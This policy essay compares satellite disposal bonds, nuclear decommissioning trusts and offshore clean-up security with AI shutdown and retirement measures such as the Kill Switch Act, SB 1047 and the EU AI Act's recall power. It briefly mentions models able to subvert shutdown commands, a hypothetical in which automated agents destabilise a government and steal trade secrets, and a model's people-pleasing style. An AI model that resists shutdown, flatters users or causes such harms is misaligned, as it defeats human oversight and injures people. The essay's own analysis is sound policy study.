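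With $35 million at stake, the same operator would hold back between 6 and 7 kg of fuel and succeed about 95 per cent of the time. The bond would have to be roughly $135 million to make a 99 per cent chance of success worthwhile. Real operators have other reasons to comply, and most now succeed without any bond, so these figures understate how many would succeed. But they show that a bond large enough to punish deliberate neglect may still be too small to make a cautious fuel reserve worthwhile. More accurate fuel measurement would reduce the reserve an operator needs, and might achieve more than a larger bond.

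### Objections and replies

The FCC itself acknowledged that an operator might have to maintain a disposal bond for 15 years or longer, which could raise costs, and that no suitable bond might yet exist. It asked whether a rule would lead sureties to create one.

If a surety charged 2 per cent a year, the premium on a $5 million bond would be $100,000 a year, or $1.5 million over 15 years. That is a small expense for a satellite earning tens of millions of dollars a year, though a new company might struggle to provide collateral on top of the premium.

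Finding a surety willing to make the promise could be harder. It would have to judge today whether a company will be solvent and competent in 15 or 20 years. It could limit its risk by committing for only a year at a time, but then it might withdraw when the operator got into difficulty, which is when the regulator most needs the bond. A regulator can guard against this by treating a cancelled bond as forfeited unless the operator replaces it in time, though sureties would charge more for such a bond.

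Eutelsat, a European satellite operator, objected that disposals typically fail unexpectedly, despite the operator's best efforts, and that collecting on a bond would not correct the failure. The FCC accepted that the dead satellite would stay in orbit, but replied that operators can make failures less likely through testing and backup systems, and that an operator with a bond at stake might begin disposal earlier when a satellite showed signs of trouble. For geostationary satellites, the second point is more persuasive, since the operator decides when to stop. The FCC still had no answer for failures the operator could not have prevented, and asked for suggestions.

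The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, argued that the bond would discourage durable satellites and investment in services that extend their lives. It said operators would use shorter-lived spacecraft, leading to more replacements, launches and debris. This seems overstated for geostationary satellites. Each year after the twentieth adds $5 million to the amount at risk, but with a 10 per cent chance of failure, the expected cost of that year is only $500,000, plus a higher premium. The association's argument about servicing is stronger, because the formula would charge the operator for the extra years and give no credit for a servicing vehicle that makes disposal more reliable.

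SpaceX, which launches and operates its own satellites, wanted rigorous enforcement with penalties for creating debris, once the government had adopted verifiable requirements. Some commenters hoped that forfeited money could pay for removing debris, but the FCC said that question was outside the scope of the proceeding. Without a programme to fund removal, a forfeited bond does not compensate the operators whose satellites the debris endangers.

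In the same document, the FCC asked whether operators should promise to reimburse the US government for any claims that other countries bring under the space treaties. It noted that Britain has capped a similar duty at 60 million euros per satellite for missions that are not high-risk. The operator pays nothing in advance, so the promise's value depends on whether the company still exists when a claim arrives, perhaps centuries later. The treaties also make a government liable for a collision in orbit only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault.

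The FCC did not adopt the disposal bond. In May 2024 the FCC's *Space Bureau Seeks to Refresh the Record on Proposed Rules* (2024) invited new comments on the 2020 proposals. The notice did not mention the bond by name, but the law firm Wiley listed it among the subjects reopened for comment in *FCC's Space Bureau Seeks to Refresh the Record on Orbital Debris Mitigation* (2024).

The notice gave more attention to "object-years", the sum of the years that each of a company's failed satellites will stay in orbit. Some licences already require a further FCC review if the total passes 100. The bureau asked whether an operator that exceeds the limit should have to stop launching until it finds and fixes the cause. This would give the regulator leverage without a bond, but only over a company that still has satellites to launch.

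In July 2026 the FCC proposed to close the proceeding that contained the bond proposal. It said debris issues were better handled in the new Part 100 proceeding, but the debris questions it asked there concern tracking and collision avoidance and do not include a disposal bond.

### The bond for launching on time

The FCC has had long experience with a different bond. Under Part 25, a company that receives a satellite licence must generally post a bond within 30 days and forfeits it to the US Treasury if it gives up the licence or misses its deadline for launching. The purpose is to stop companies from holding orbital positions and frequencies that they have no real plan to use. For a geostationary satellite the amount is:

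$1,000,000 + $2,000,000 × D/1827

D is the number of days since the grant, up to 1,827 (five years). A company that gives up after two and a half years loses about $2 million, and one that misses the five-year deadline loses $3 million. For other orbits, the bond rises from $1 million to $5 million over six years. The FCC releases the bond once the operator meets the deadline, so the bond ends long before disposal is due.

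Part 100 abolishes the launch bond for geostationary satellites but keeps the five-year deadline. Supporters argued that building and launching such a satellite already costs too much for anyone to hold a licence without using it, and that bonds burden new companies most. SES, a large satellite operator, replied that without a bond there would be little penalty for missing the deadline. TechFreedom also wanted to keep the bond.

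A bond remains only for systems in other orbits whose operators ask to join a "processing round", which gives them priority over later applicants for the same frequencies. They must post $10 million at the start, and the amount falls as they launch:

$10,000,000 − $10,000,000 × D/(0.9 × A)

Here D is the number of satellites launched and A is the number authorised. A company authorised to launch 1,000 satellites would still have $5 million at risk after launching 450, and nothing after 900. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, notes that existing licensees must keep their bonds until Part 100 takes effect.

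The FCC reversed the direction of the bond partly because it had found from experience that a bond that starts small and grows does little to make companies surrender speculative licences, and makes it cheap to apply for one. The bond in the 2020 disposal proposal also started small and grew, with better reason, because the risk of a failed disposal increases as a satellite ages. But an operator applying for a licence might have given little thought to a payment that would become large only after twenty years.

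Once Part 100 is in force, a geostationary operator will have no money at stake in advance for launching its satellite or disposing of it.

### Nuclear plants: a fund outside the owner's control

American nuclear plants have a much larger disposal problem. Dismantling a reactor and removing its radioactive parts costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the work comes after the plant has stopped earning money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, adopted rules in 1988 that require owners to provide for this cost in advance. An owner can pay the whole sum at the start, build it up over time or provide a guarantee. Most have used trust funds. An owner may not just record a reserve in its own accounts, because it could then spend the cash on something else.

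The NRC sets a minimum for each reactor by formula. For a large reactor of the most common type, the pressurised water reactor, the base is $105 million in 1986 money. The owner multiplies this by:

0.65 L + 0.13 E + 0.22 B

L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and radioactive waste burial, each divided by its 1986 level. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial ten times as much, the multiplier is 4.54 and the minimum is about $477 million. The formula covers radioactive parts of the plant but not storing used fuel or demolishing clean buildings.

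Regulated utilities filled their funds largely through charges on customers' electricity bills. Together the funds hold tens of billions of dollars. Owners may count on investment growth, normally up to 2 per cent a year above inflation. They report to the NRC every two years, and every year once the plant is within five years of closing. At that point they must also prepare a preliminary estimate of the actual cost of decommissioning.

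The NRC also controls when owners can spend the money. An owner can spend 3 per cent of the formula amount on planning while the plant is running, and another 20 per cent after closing the plant and filing its plans. It can spend the rest only after submitting a detailed cost estimate for the site.

Regular checks have exposed shortfalls early enough to fix them. After the stock market fell in 2008, the NRC told the owners of 18 plants that their funds appeared too small. Many had years of operation left for investments to recover or owners to pay in more. The formula is less reliable. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared its results with detailed estimates for 12 reactors. For five, the formula produced only 57 to 76 per cent of the detailed estimate. A fund can therefore meet the legal minimum and still be well short of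 the real cost.

The trusts have also survived bankruptcies and sales. FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, filed for bankruptcy in 2018, and its decommissioning money stayed in trust for the plants. In 2010 the utility Exelon transferred its closed Zion plant in Illinois, along with its licence and trust, to a subsidiary of the waste company EnergySolutions, which dismantled the plant. The NRC must approve such transfers, so it can examine the buyer and the fund together.

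### Offshore oil and gas: large duties, little security

Companies that produce oil and gas in US federal waters must plug their wells and remove their platforms, normally within a year of the end of the lease. They also post bonds, but the standard bond is at most $3 million for all of a company's leases in a region, which may not cover removing one large platform. The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which manages the leases, can demand more, but for many years it often didn't if the company, a co-owner or a former owner looked financially strong.

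The GAO reported in 2024 that the bureau held about $3.5 billion in additional bonds, enough to cover 5 to 9 per cent of the estimated $40 billion to $70 billion in clean-up costs. These figures overstate the risk to taxpayers, because oil companies with ample money owe much of the total. But by June 2023, more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico had passed their clean-up deadlines.

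Former owners provide the main protection, because a company that sells its share of a lease remains liable for the wells and platforms that existed when it sold. The oil company Apache sold its shallow-water fields in the Gulf to Fieldwood Energy in 2013. Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, and responsibility for much of the clean-up returned to Apache. Apache had demanded a trust fund, bonds and letters of credit when it sold, but these did not cover the whole cost.

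This liability gives sellers a reason to choose their buyers carefully and to demand security even when the regulator doesn't. It works less well where every former owner is financially weak or has disappeared. It also encouraged the bureau to accept less security from current owners, assuming that someone richer would pay.

A rule adopted in April 2024 was meant to change this. To avoid posting additional security, a company would need an investment-grade credit rating, or oil and gas reserves worth at least three times the clean-up cost. It could no longer rely on the financial strength of former owners. The bureau expected the rule to bring in $6.9 billion of new security, phased in over three years. Several Gulf states sued, and in May 2025 the Interior Department, under a new administration, announced it would revise the rule to reduce the cost to industry. An attempt to tighten the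 requirements in 2016 had also stalled after a change of government.

### Why the nuclear funds did better

Both industries can estimate the cost of the work years ahead, though not exactly, so predictability can't explain most of the difference in results. Nuclear owners paid into their funds while the plants were earning and could not take the money back when business was poor, whereas offshore companies kept most of their money. An oil company is likely to look strong enough not to need a bond when its fields are productive and prices are high, but by the time it looks weak it may be unable to buy one.

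Regular re-estimation helps only if someone has to act on the result. The government also had estimates of offshore clean-up costs, and the shortfall in security was known. The NRC could tell an owner to close a gap under a settled rule, but the offshore regulator had to decide case by case whether to ask for more security, and companies fought its attempts.

Regardless of how the funds were designed, many nuclear utilities could also pass the cost to customers who had no other supplier. Oil producers sell at world prices and satellite operators compete with one another, so both have more reason to resist paying in advance. Nuclear plants are also easier to check than offshore wells because there are far fewer of them.

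A nuclear-style fund would have a further weakness for satellites, because the operator runs out of fuel rather than money. The fund would be useful only if it could pay for a visit from another spacecraft, and Orbit Fab's advertised price of $20 million for a fuel delivery is twice the FCC's suggested flat bond. Until servicing becomes cheaper and more widely available, financial security for satellites has to work mainly through the threat of forfeiture. The same would be true of security for an AI model on its developer's own servers, where the main cost of a shutdown is lost income.

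## Shutdown and retirement duties proposed or enacted for AI

Lawmakers and campaigners have written many provisions for stopping dangerous AI models but hardly any for retiring ordinary ones. Many of the provisions for dangerous models also apply before release, when the developer has no customers to lose. By contrast, the FCC's disposal rule covers harmless satellites too, and operators must dispose of them after they have earned money for years.

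### Licences for developers

Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for frontier models in 2023. They also wanted developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to respond to new information about its abilities and uses. Developers could respond by withdrawing the model, but the paper did not propose a date by which its service should end.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, has since proposed a more detailed scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would turn the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Cloud companies and data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware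 and check who their customers are. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would take more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the compute licence would cover sites much too small to train a frontier model quickly.

The third licence is for companies that build applications on a licensed model. The regulator would approve an application automatically unless it made the model significantly more capable. These licences would give the regulator a list of the businesses that a shutdown would interrupt. The FCC needs such a list less, because few people besides a satellite's owner and customers notice when it retires.

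The shutdown duty is part of the training licence. An applicant must submit a plan for reducing risks, including "shutdown procedures for AI systems that pose unacceptable levels of risk". As with the FCC's debris plan, the developer must write the procedures before the system exists. However, a satellite operator carries out its plan when the satellite gets old, whereas a developer has to shut down a model only if it proves too dangerous, so a model that stayed within the limits could run indefinitely.

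Under ControlAI's proposal, a safety board within the regulator could order the shutdown of a model or an application. If a developer broke the scheme's prohibitions, which include building AI that surpasses human intelligence or that improves other AI systems, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its systems and prosecute it. The proposal does not set a separate penalty for failing to carry out the shutdown plan. Losing a training licence would hurt a developer that wanted to build another model, because it would depend on the regulator as DISH depended on the FCC for its next satellite.

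### Bills in the US Congress

The proposal closest to an off switch is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

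The bill would therefore require a developer to keep the switch working throughout the model's service and to use it when the department ordered. The first duty resembles a satellite operator's fuel reserve, since both cost something every year and are useless if missing when needed. The switch would be easier to check than fuel, because a developer can test it on a few servers without ending the service.

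The second duty raises harder problems. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier warned that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The scope of a shutdown matters in practice. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for everyone to comply with an order about foreign nationals.

Lieu has since won the chair of the House Democratic caucus. He wants Congress to pass shutdown powers in the few weeks before newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

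The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before developing a model and need final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) covers a similar bill in Britain.

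Most of the bill's duties are pauses, but some would affect models already in use. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

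The bill also bans "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary. The first listed trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason pointed out that the sponsors described today's models in their press release as able to automate such research, so by their account the bill would outlaw models already in use. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the models with these traits are the ones frontier developers sell.

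If Reason is right, the ban would force developers to withdraw many existing models on the day it took effect, unless Congress exempted those models or gave developers time to comply. The FCC exempted satellites already in orbit from its height rule because their owners could not add fuel. An AI developer could comply by switching its models off, so it would have a weaker case for an exemption.

Retiring a banned model would also not satisfy a ban on possession, because a stored copy would presumably still break the law. Anthropic could therefore not simply keep the weights, as it has promised to do. It would have to remove the banned trait or destroy its copies, a choice that satellite operators do not face.

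A third, narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938, 2025), would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their models and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, that minimum is less than 4 per cent of a day's revenue. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. The text on congress.wiki lists "potential nationalization" among the options the department should develop for managing superintelligence. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill sets no end date for the models.

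None of these bills is likely to pass soon in its present form. Cappelletti, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), judged that the Sanders–Casar bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. All three bills will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed them, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a new law would normally still need the president's signature.

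### What Anthropic's chief executive has asked for

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He based it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

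The government's strongest powers under the outline apply before a model is released. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, describes powers to block a model's release and to block an internal training run. Under the last principle, a qualified agency would hold back a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train". His summary includes no power to withdraw a model that customers already use, although a developer that had to assess its models regularly might find reasons to withdraw one itself.

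Amodei's proposed speed limit would legally require a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build its successor. This is closer than most AI proposals to the certainty of the satellite rule, because developers would know the duty in advance and nobody would first have to prove the model dangerous. However, it would delay only one use of a new model and wouldn't require developers to retire old ones.

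Amodei also wants developers to remain liable in court when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed, but added that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. Liability could still give a developer a reason to retire a model before any regulator ordered it to. If a developer learned that criminals had found a reliable way around an old model's safeguards and kept selling the model, people harmed afterwards would have a stronger claim than those harmed before the developer knew.

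According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Politico obtained a confidential earlier draft bill from the company that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A threshold that high suits a government that wants to stop rare disasters without interfering much with ordinary business. It would be no use for retiring models on schedule, since nearly every old model would fall below it.

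### California and New York

California came close to enacting a shutdown duty in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to build in the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and any modified versions the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol detailing the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown.

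The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. Satellites have no equivalent, since usually only the operator can command the spacecraft.

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by an independent firm and let the state attorney general sue. If a violation caused death, serious damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The first figure matches the flat bond that the FCC suggested for satellites, but a developer would have paid it only after a violation had caused such harm or an imminent threat.

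The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but not to rehearse one or help customers prepare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main objection, which did not depend on the shutdown duty, was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later without that duty. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their frontier models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion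 in damage, the same figures as in Anthropic's draft bill.

SB 53 does make a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework to withdraw every model after three years, the state could in principle fine it for missing the date. The FCC similarly enforced a 300 km promise by DISH that the general rule had not required.

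Unlike DISH, which could not change its licence by itself, a California developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. It only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. A developer that regretted promising to retire a profitable model could withdraw the promise before it fell due. The $1 million penalty is also small, since a company with just enough revenue to count as large earns that much in about 18 hours.

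New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such ban. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

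### The European Union's power to recall a model

The European Union has the clearest legal power over models already on sale. Its AI Act covers "general-purpose" AI models and places the strictest duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can evaluate these models. Under Article 93, it may then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one where this is "necessary and appropriate".

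The word "ask" understates the Commission's power, because it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A fine of 3 per cent equals about 11 days of revenue, so a developer that earned half its income from the model would recover it by keeping the model on sale for another 22 days. A developer that openly defied the Commission could expect further action, but the fine alone would not always outweigh the income from a successful model.

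Article 93 also lets the Commission create something like a satellite licence condition. Before it orders any measures, its staff can open talks with the developer. If the developer offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. A promise to retire the model by a certain date might qualify. But the developer would be making that promise while under investigation for a suspected problem, and most models would never reach that stage.

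A code of practice published in 2025 explains how developers can meet the act's duties. Signatories agree not to release a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary. The developer makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, subject to the Commission's review.

### Voluntary promises

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model. No regulator checks whether the companies keep these commitments, and a company that breaks one risks only its reputation. ControlAI's training licence would turn the commitments into legal duties.

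A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Sanders argued that none of the companies making such promises had taken meaningful steps to fulfill them, and presented the bill as a way to make them do so. Casar told Roll Call that no other industry works on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

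The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework linked safeguards to measured levels of capability. A model with "high" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needed them during development. The company reserved the right to adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. This provision is honest about competitive pressure, but it weakens the promise when keeping it would most disadvantage the company.

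Newer promises also concern the pace of AI development. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, a small fraction of the period Amodei wants in law, as Parekh noted in an earlier post. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but proposed no government role or means of enforcement.

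AI companies publish retirement dates for their models, but these mainly protect customers from losing a model too soon. Anthropic's model list has given each current model a retirement date of "not sooner than" a certain day, usually about a year after release. OpenAI promises minimum notice before it withdraws a model. Both companies are committing to keep a model running for at least a certain time, rather than to shut it down.

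### No model has to retire on a fixed date

None of these laws, proposals or promises requires a developer to set a deadline at release for ending a model's service, and none sets a condition for retiring a model that has caused no concern. For the Kill Switch and superintelligence bills, this conclusion is based on their sponsors' descriptions, and Congress could add such a duty later. The table sorts the main measures by what they would require developers to do.

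| Text | Status in December 2026 | Emergency withdrawal | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licence | Proposal | Shutdown plan in the application; regulator can order a shutdown | No large training run without a licence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Working switch; government can order its use | – |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in both houses | Removal of banned abilities; destruction of superintelligence | Ban, temporary pause and approval before release |
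| S. 2938 | Senate bill | – | No deployment without joining the testing programme |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | – | Government can block training or release |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Full shutdown capability and written conditions for using it | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Enacted | Only if the company's own framework promises it | Only if the company's own framework promises it |
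| EU AI Act | In force | Commission can require withdrawal or recall | Commission can restrict sale |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | – | No development or deployment above the company's risk limits |

SB 1047 came closest to the satellite rule in form, because the developer would have had to write down its conditions for a shutdown before training the model. A regulator could later have compared those conditions with what happened, just as an investigator could compare a satellite's disposal triggers with its fuel records. But the bill's conditions concerned danger, whereas a satellite operator has to act because time has passed, even if nobody has shown that the satellite is likely to hit anything.

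The gap is understandable because lawmakers worry about new models, which are the most capable, and developers usually replace old models without being told to. Dead satellites accumulate in the geostationary ring if nobody moves them, whereas an unused model on its developer's own servers stops running by itself. A retirement duty could therefore make a difference only for old models that developers would prefer to keep.

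### The case for a retirement duty

To use an emergency power, a government has to decide that a model is too risky, often on incomplete evidence, while the developer objects, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If the licence already set a shutdown date, the regulator would only have to check whether the model was still answering requests after that date, which almost any customer could do.

A model can also become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to responding when a released model proves dangerous, describes how outside researchers find better ways to write instructions for a model, connect it to other software or let it work through long tasks alone. Each discovery can add abilities that nobody tested before release. A safety assessment therefore goes out of date, and a fixed end date for the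 model's service would limit how long anyone could rely on that assessment.

The same guide describes a hypothetical company that raises its customers' hourly request limit after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes automated agents practical for the first time. Some customers use them to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents steal trade secrets from chip companies. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in critical services such as energy, and emails the customers affected. It then contacts critical customers who were not on the approved list to help them switch to other systems.

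O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree backup options with customers in advance and to write the right to restrict or withdraw a model into their contracts. Without this preparation, a developer may hesitate to do either because it fears lawsuits, lost income or damage to its reputation. Preparation lowers the cost of keeping the promise (C in the earlier inequality), so it could improve compliance more than a larger fine would. It would also make an emergency withdrawal easier.

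A retirement date in the contract would give customers a reason to make those preparations. Few businesses will pay to test a backup for an emergency that may never come. Regular retirements would also show the developer which customers had no alternative. An operator that has moved several satellites to graveyard orbits knows more about the job than one doing it for the first time, and the same is probably true of withdrawing AI models.

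### The case against

Age is a poor measure of danger for an AI model. Unlike a satellite, a model does not wear out or occupy an orbit that others need, and an old model is usually less capable than its replacement. A duty to retire old models could push customers towards newer ones that are more capable and have a shorter safety record. A regulator that wants to reduce the risk from AI would often do better to leave the old model alone and examine the new one.

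A duty to retire a model by a set date might also be unnecessary. Developers already retire models voluntarily, often within two or three years, so any date a regulator could reasonably choose at release might come after the model was gone. The duty would then affect only the few models that were still popular, whose withdrawal would harm users most. Supporters can reply that the developers of those models most need a commitment, but popularity alone is not a reason to withdraw a model.

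Withdrawing a model harms users even when nothing goes wrong. A hospital that has tested one version of a model for a particular task would have to repeat the tests with another, and researchers who want to reproduce an experiment need the original. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that customers may come to depend on a model's abilities, which makes it difficult to restrict, so they recommended a range of responses. These include blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests, removing features, banning certain uses and, in the most serious cases, shutting the model down. A retirement date would shut the model down without trying the milder responses first.

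Choosing the date would be difficult too. Engineers can estimate a satellite's life from its fuel, but nobody knows at release when an AI model will stop being useful or when its safeguards will fail. A cautious developer would ask for a distant date, and one whose model was still profitable would ask for an extension, as satellite operators routinely did. AI developers could justify an extension more easily, since their models would still work as well as on the first day.

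A condition could replace the date, but it would be hard to write. "When the safeguards no longer work" is a test of whether the model is dangerous, so it would revive the arguments that the date was meant to avoid. "When a better model is available" would let the developer decide when to shut the model down, because the developer controls when a successor is released. The FCC's undefined phrase "useful life" has the same weakness.

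As a middle course, the developer's permission to offer the model could lapse after, say, two years unless the developer repeated the safety tests with the latest methods and showed that its customers could cope with a withdrawal. A model that passed could stay in use, which answers the objection that older models are not necessarily dangerous. The work of proving safety would also fall to the developer, which has the information. But a regulator might renew the permission almost automatically if the model were popular and thousands of businesses depended on it.

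Competition affects every version of the duty. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may lose ground to rivals that do not, and recommended an industry-wide approach. A legal duty would bind all licensed developers equally, so none would lose customers to another licensee for obeying it first. It would not bind developers abroad that served customers without a licence, or stop people from running models they had already downloaded.

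## What developers did when withdrawing a model was costly

No licence has yet required an AI developer to withdraw a model by a set date. The closest evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, when OpenAI retired a popular model and had to bring it back, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off its newest models, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

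When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some people had grown attached to the model and its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). One reason OpenAI (2026) gave for restoring the model was that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

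OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. During that time it released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, adjusting their personality and creative abilities in response to the complaints, and let users choose how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT should sound. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

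That figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. If one user in twenty was a subscriber, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers. The group was still small, and OpenAI could now offer them a newer model that it had changed with their complaints in mind.

Restoring GPT-4o to ChatGPT in August 2025 probably cost OpenAI little, because it was still running the model for businesses that used the API. OpenAI scheduled one API version to shut down in February 2026 and another in October. It plans to shut down the last two on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A licence with a retirement date would have to specify which of these services the date covered.

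OpenAI had not promised to retire GPT-4o, so it broke no commitment by restoring it. The episode is better evidence of the pressure a developer would face after making such a promise. GPT-5 was ready, but the users who complained did not accept it as a replacement. If a licence had required OpenAI to retire GPT-4o that August, the company would have had to disappoint paying customers or ask the regulator for more time.

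### How often retirement dates hold

Most retirements attract much less attention. Developers publish the dates in advance, so anyone can compare them with what happened later.

| Developer | Retirements counted | Date kept | Date moved | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 completed rounds, 2024–2026 | 9 | 1, by six days | 0 |
| OpenAI | 18 models on its August 2026 list, due in December or January | 18 unchanged in November | 0 | 0 |
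| Google | 9 rounds due in 2026 | 7 | 1, by two months | 1 |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the ten rounds, which covered 20 model versions. Anthropic gave at least 60 days' notice each time, as it promises. It changed only one retirement date, retiring two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 28 October 2025 instead of 22 October as first planned.

The count could miss other changes, because Anthropic overwrites old dates. Its list now gives 28 October without mentioning the change, but the October 2025 version still showed the original date. Successive versions of the list confirm that Anthropic kept the dates for Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 3. For most of the other rounds, the count relies on dates that Anthropic could have changed without leaving a record.

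Anthropic had also published an earliest possible retirement date for seven of the retired models, and it retired none of them before that date. It retired two on the date itself, and the median delay after the date was about a month. Claude Haiku 3 stayed in service for more than 13 months after its earliest date. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be running on their platforms.

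All 18 OpenAI dates in the table were the same in August and November 2026, but most had not yet arrived. OpenAI's older entries suggest that it once reversed a shutdown decision. In March 2023 it gave three days' notice that it would shut down code-davinci-002, a programming model, but a later entry lists the model's shutdown date as January 2024. A version of one speech model also appears as shut down in July 2026 on the August list, but as still running on the November list. OpenAI either brought it back or made a mistake in one of the lists.

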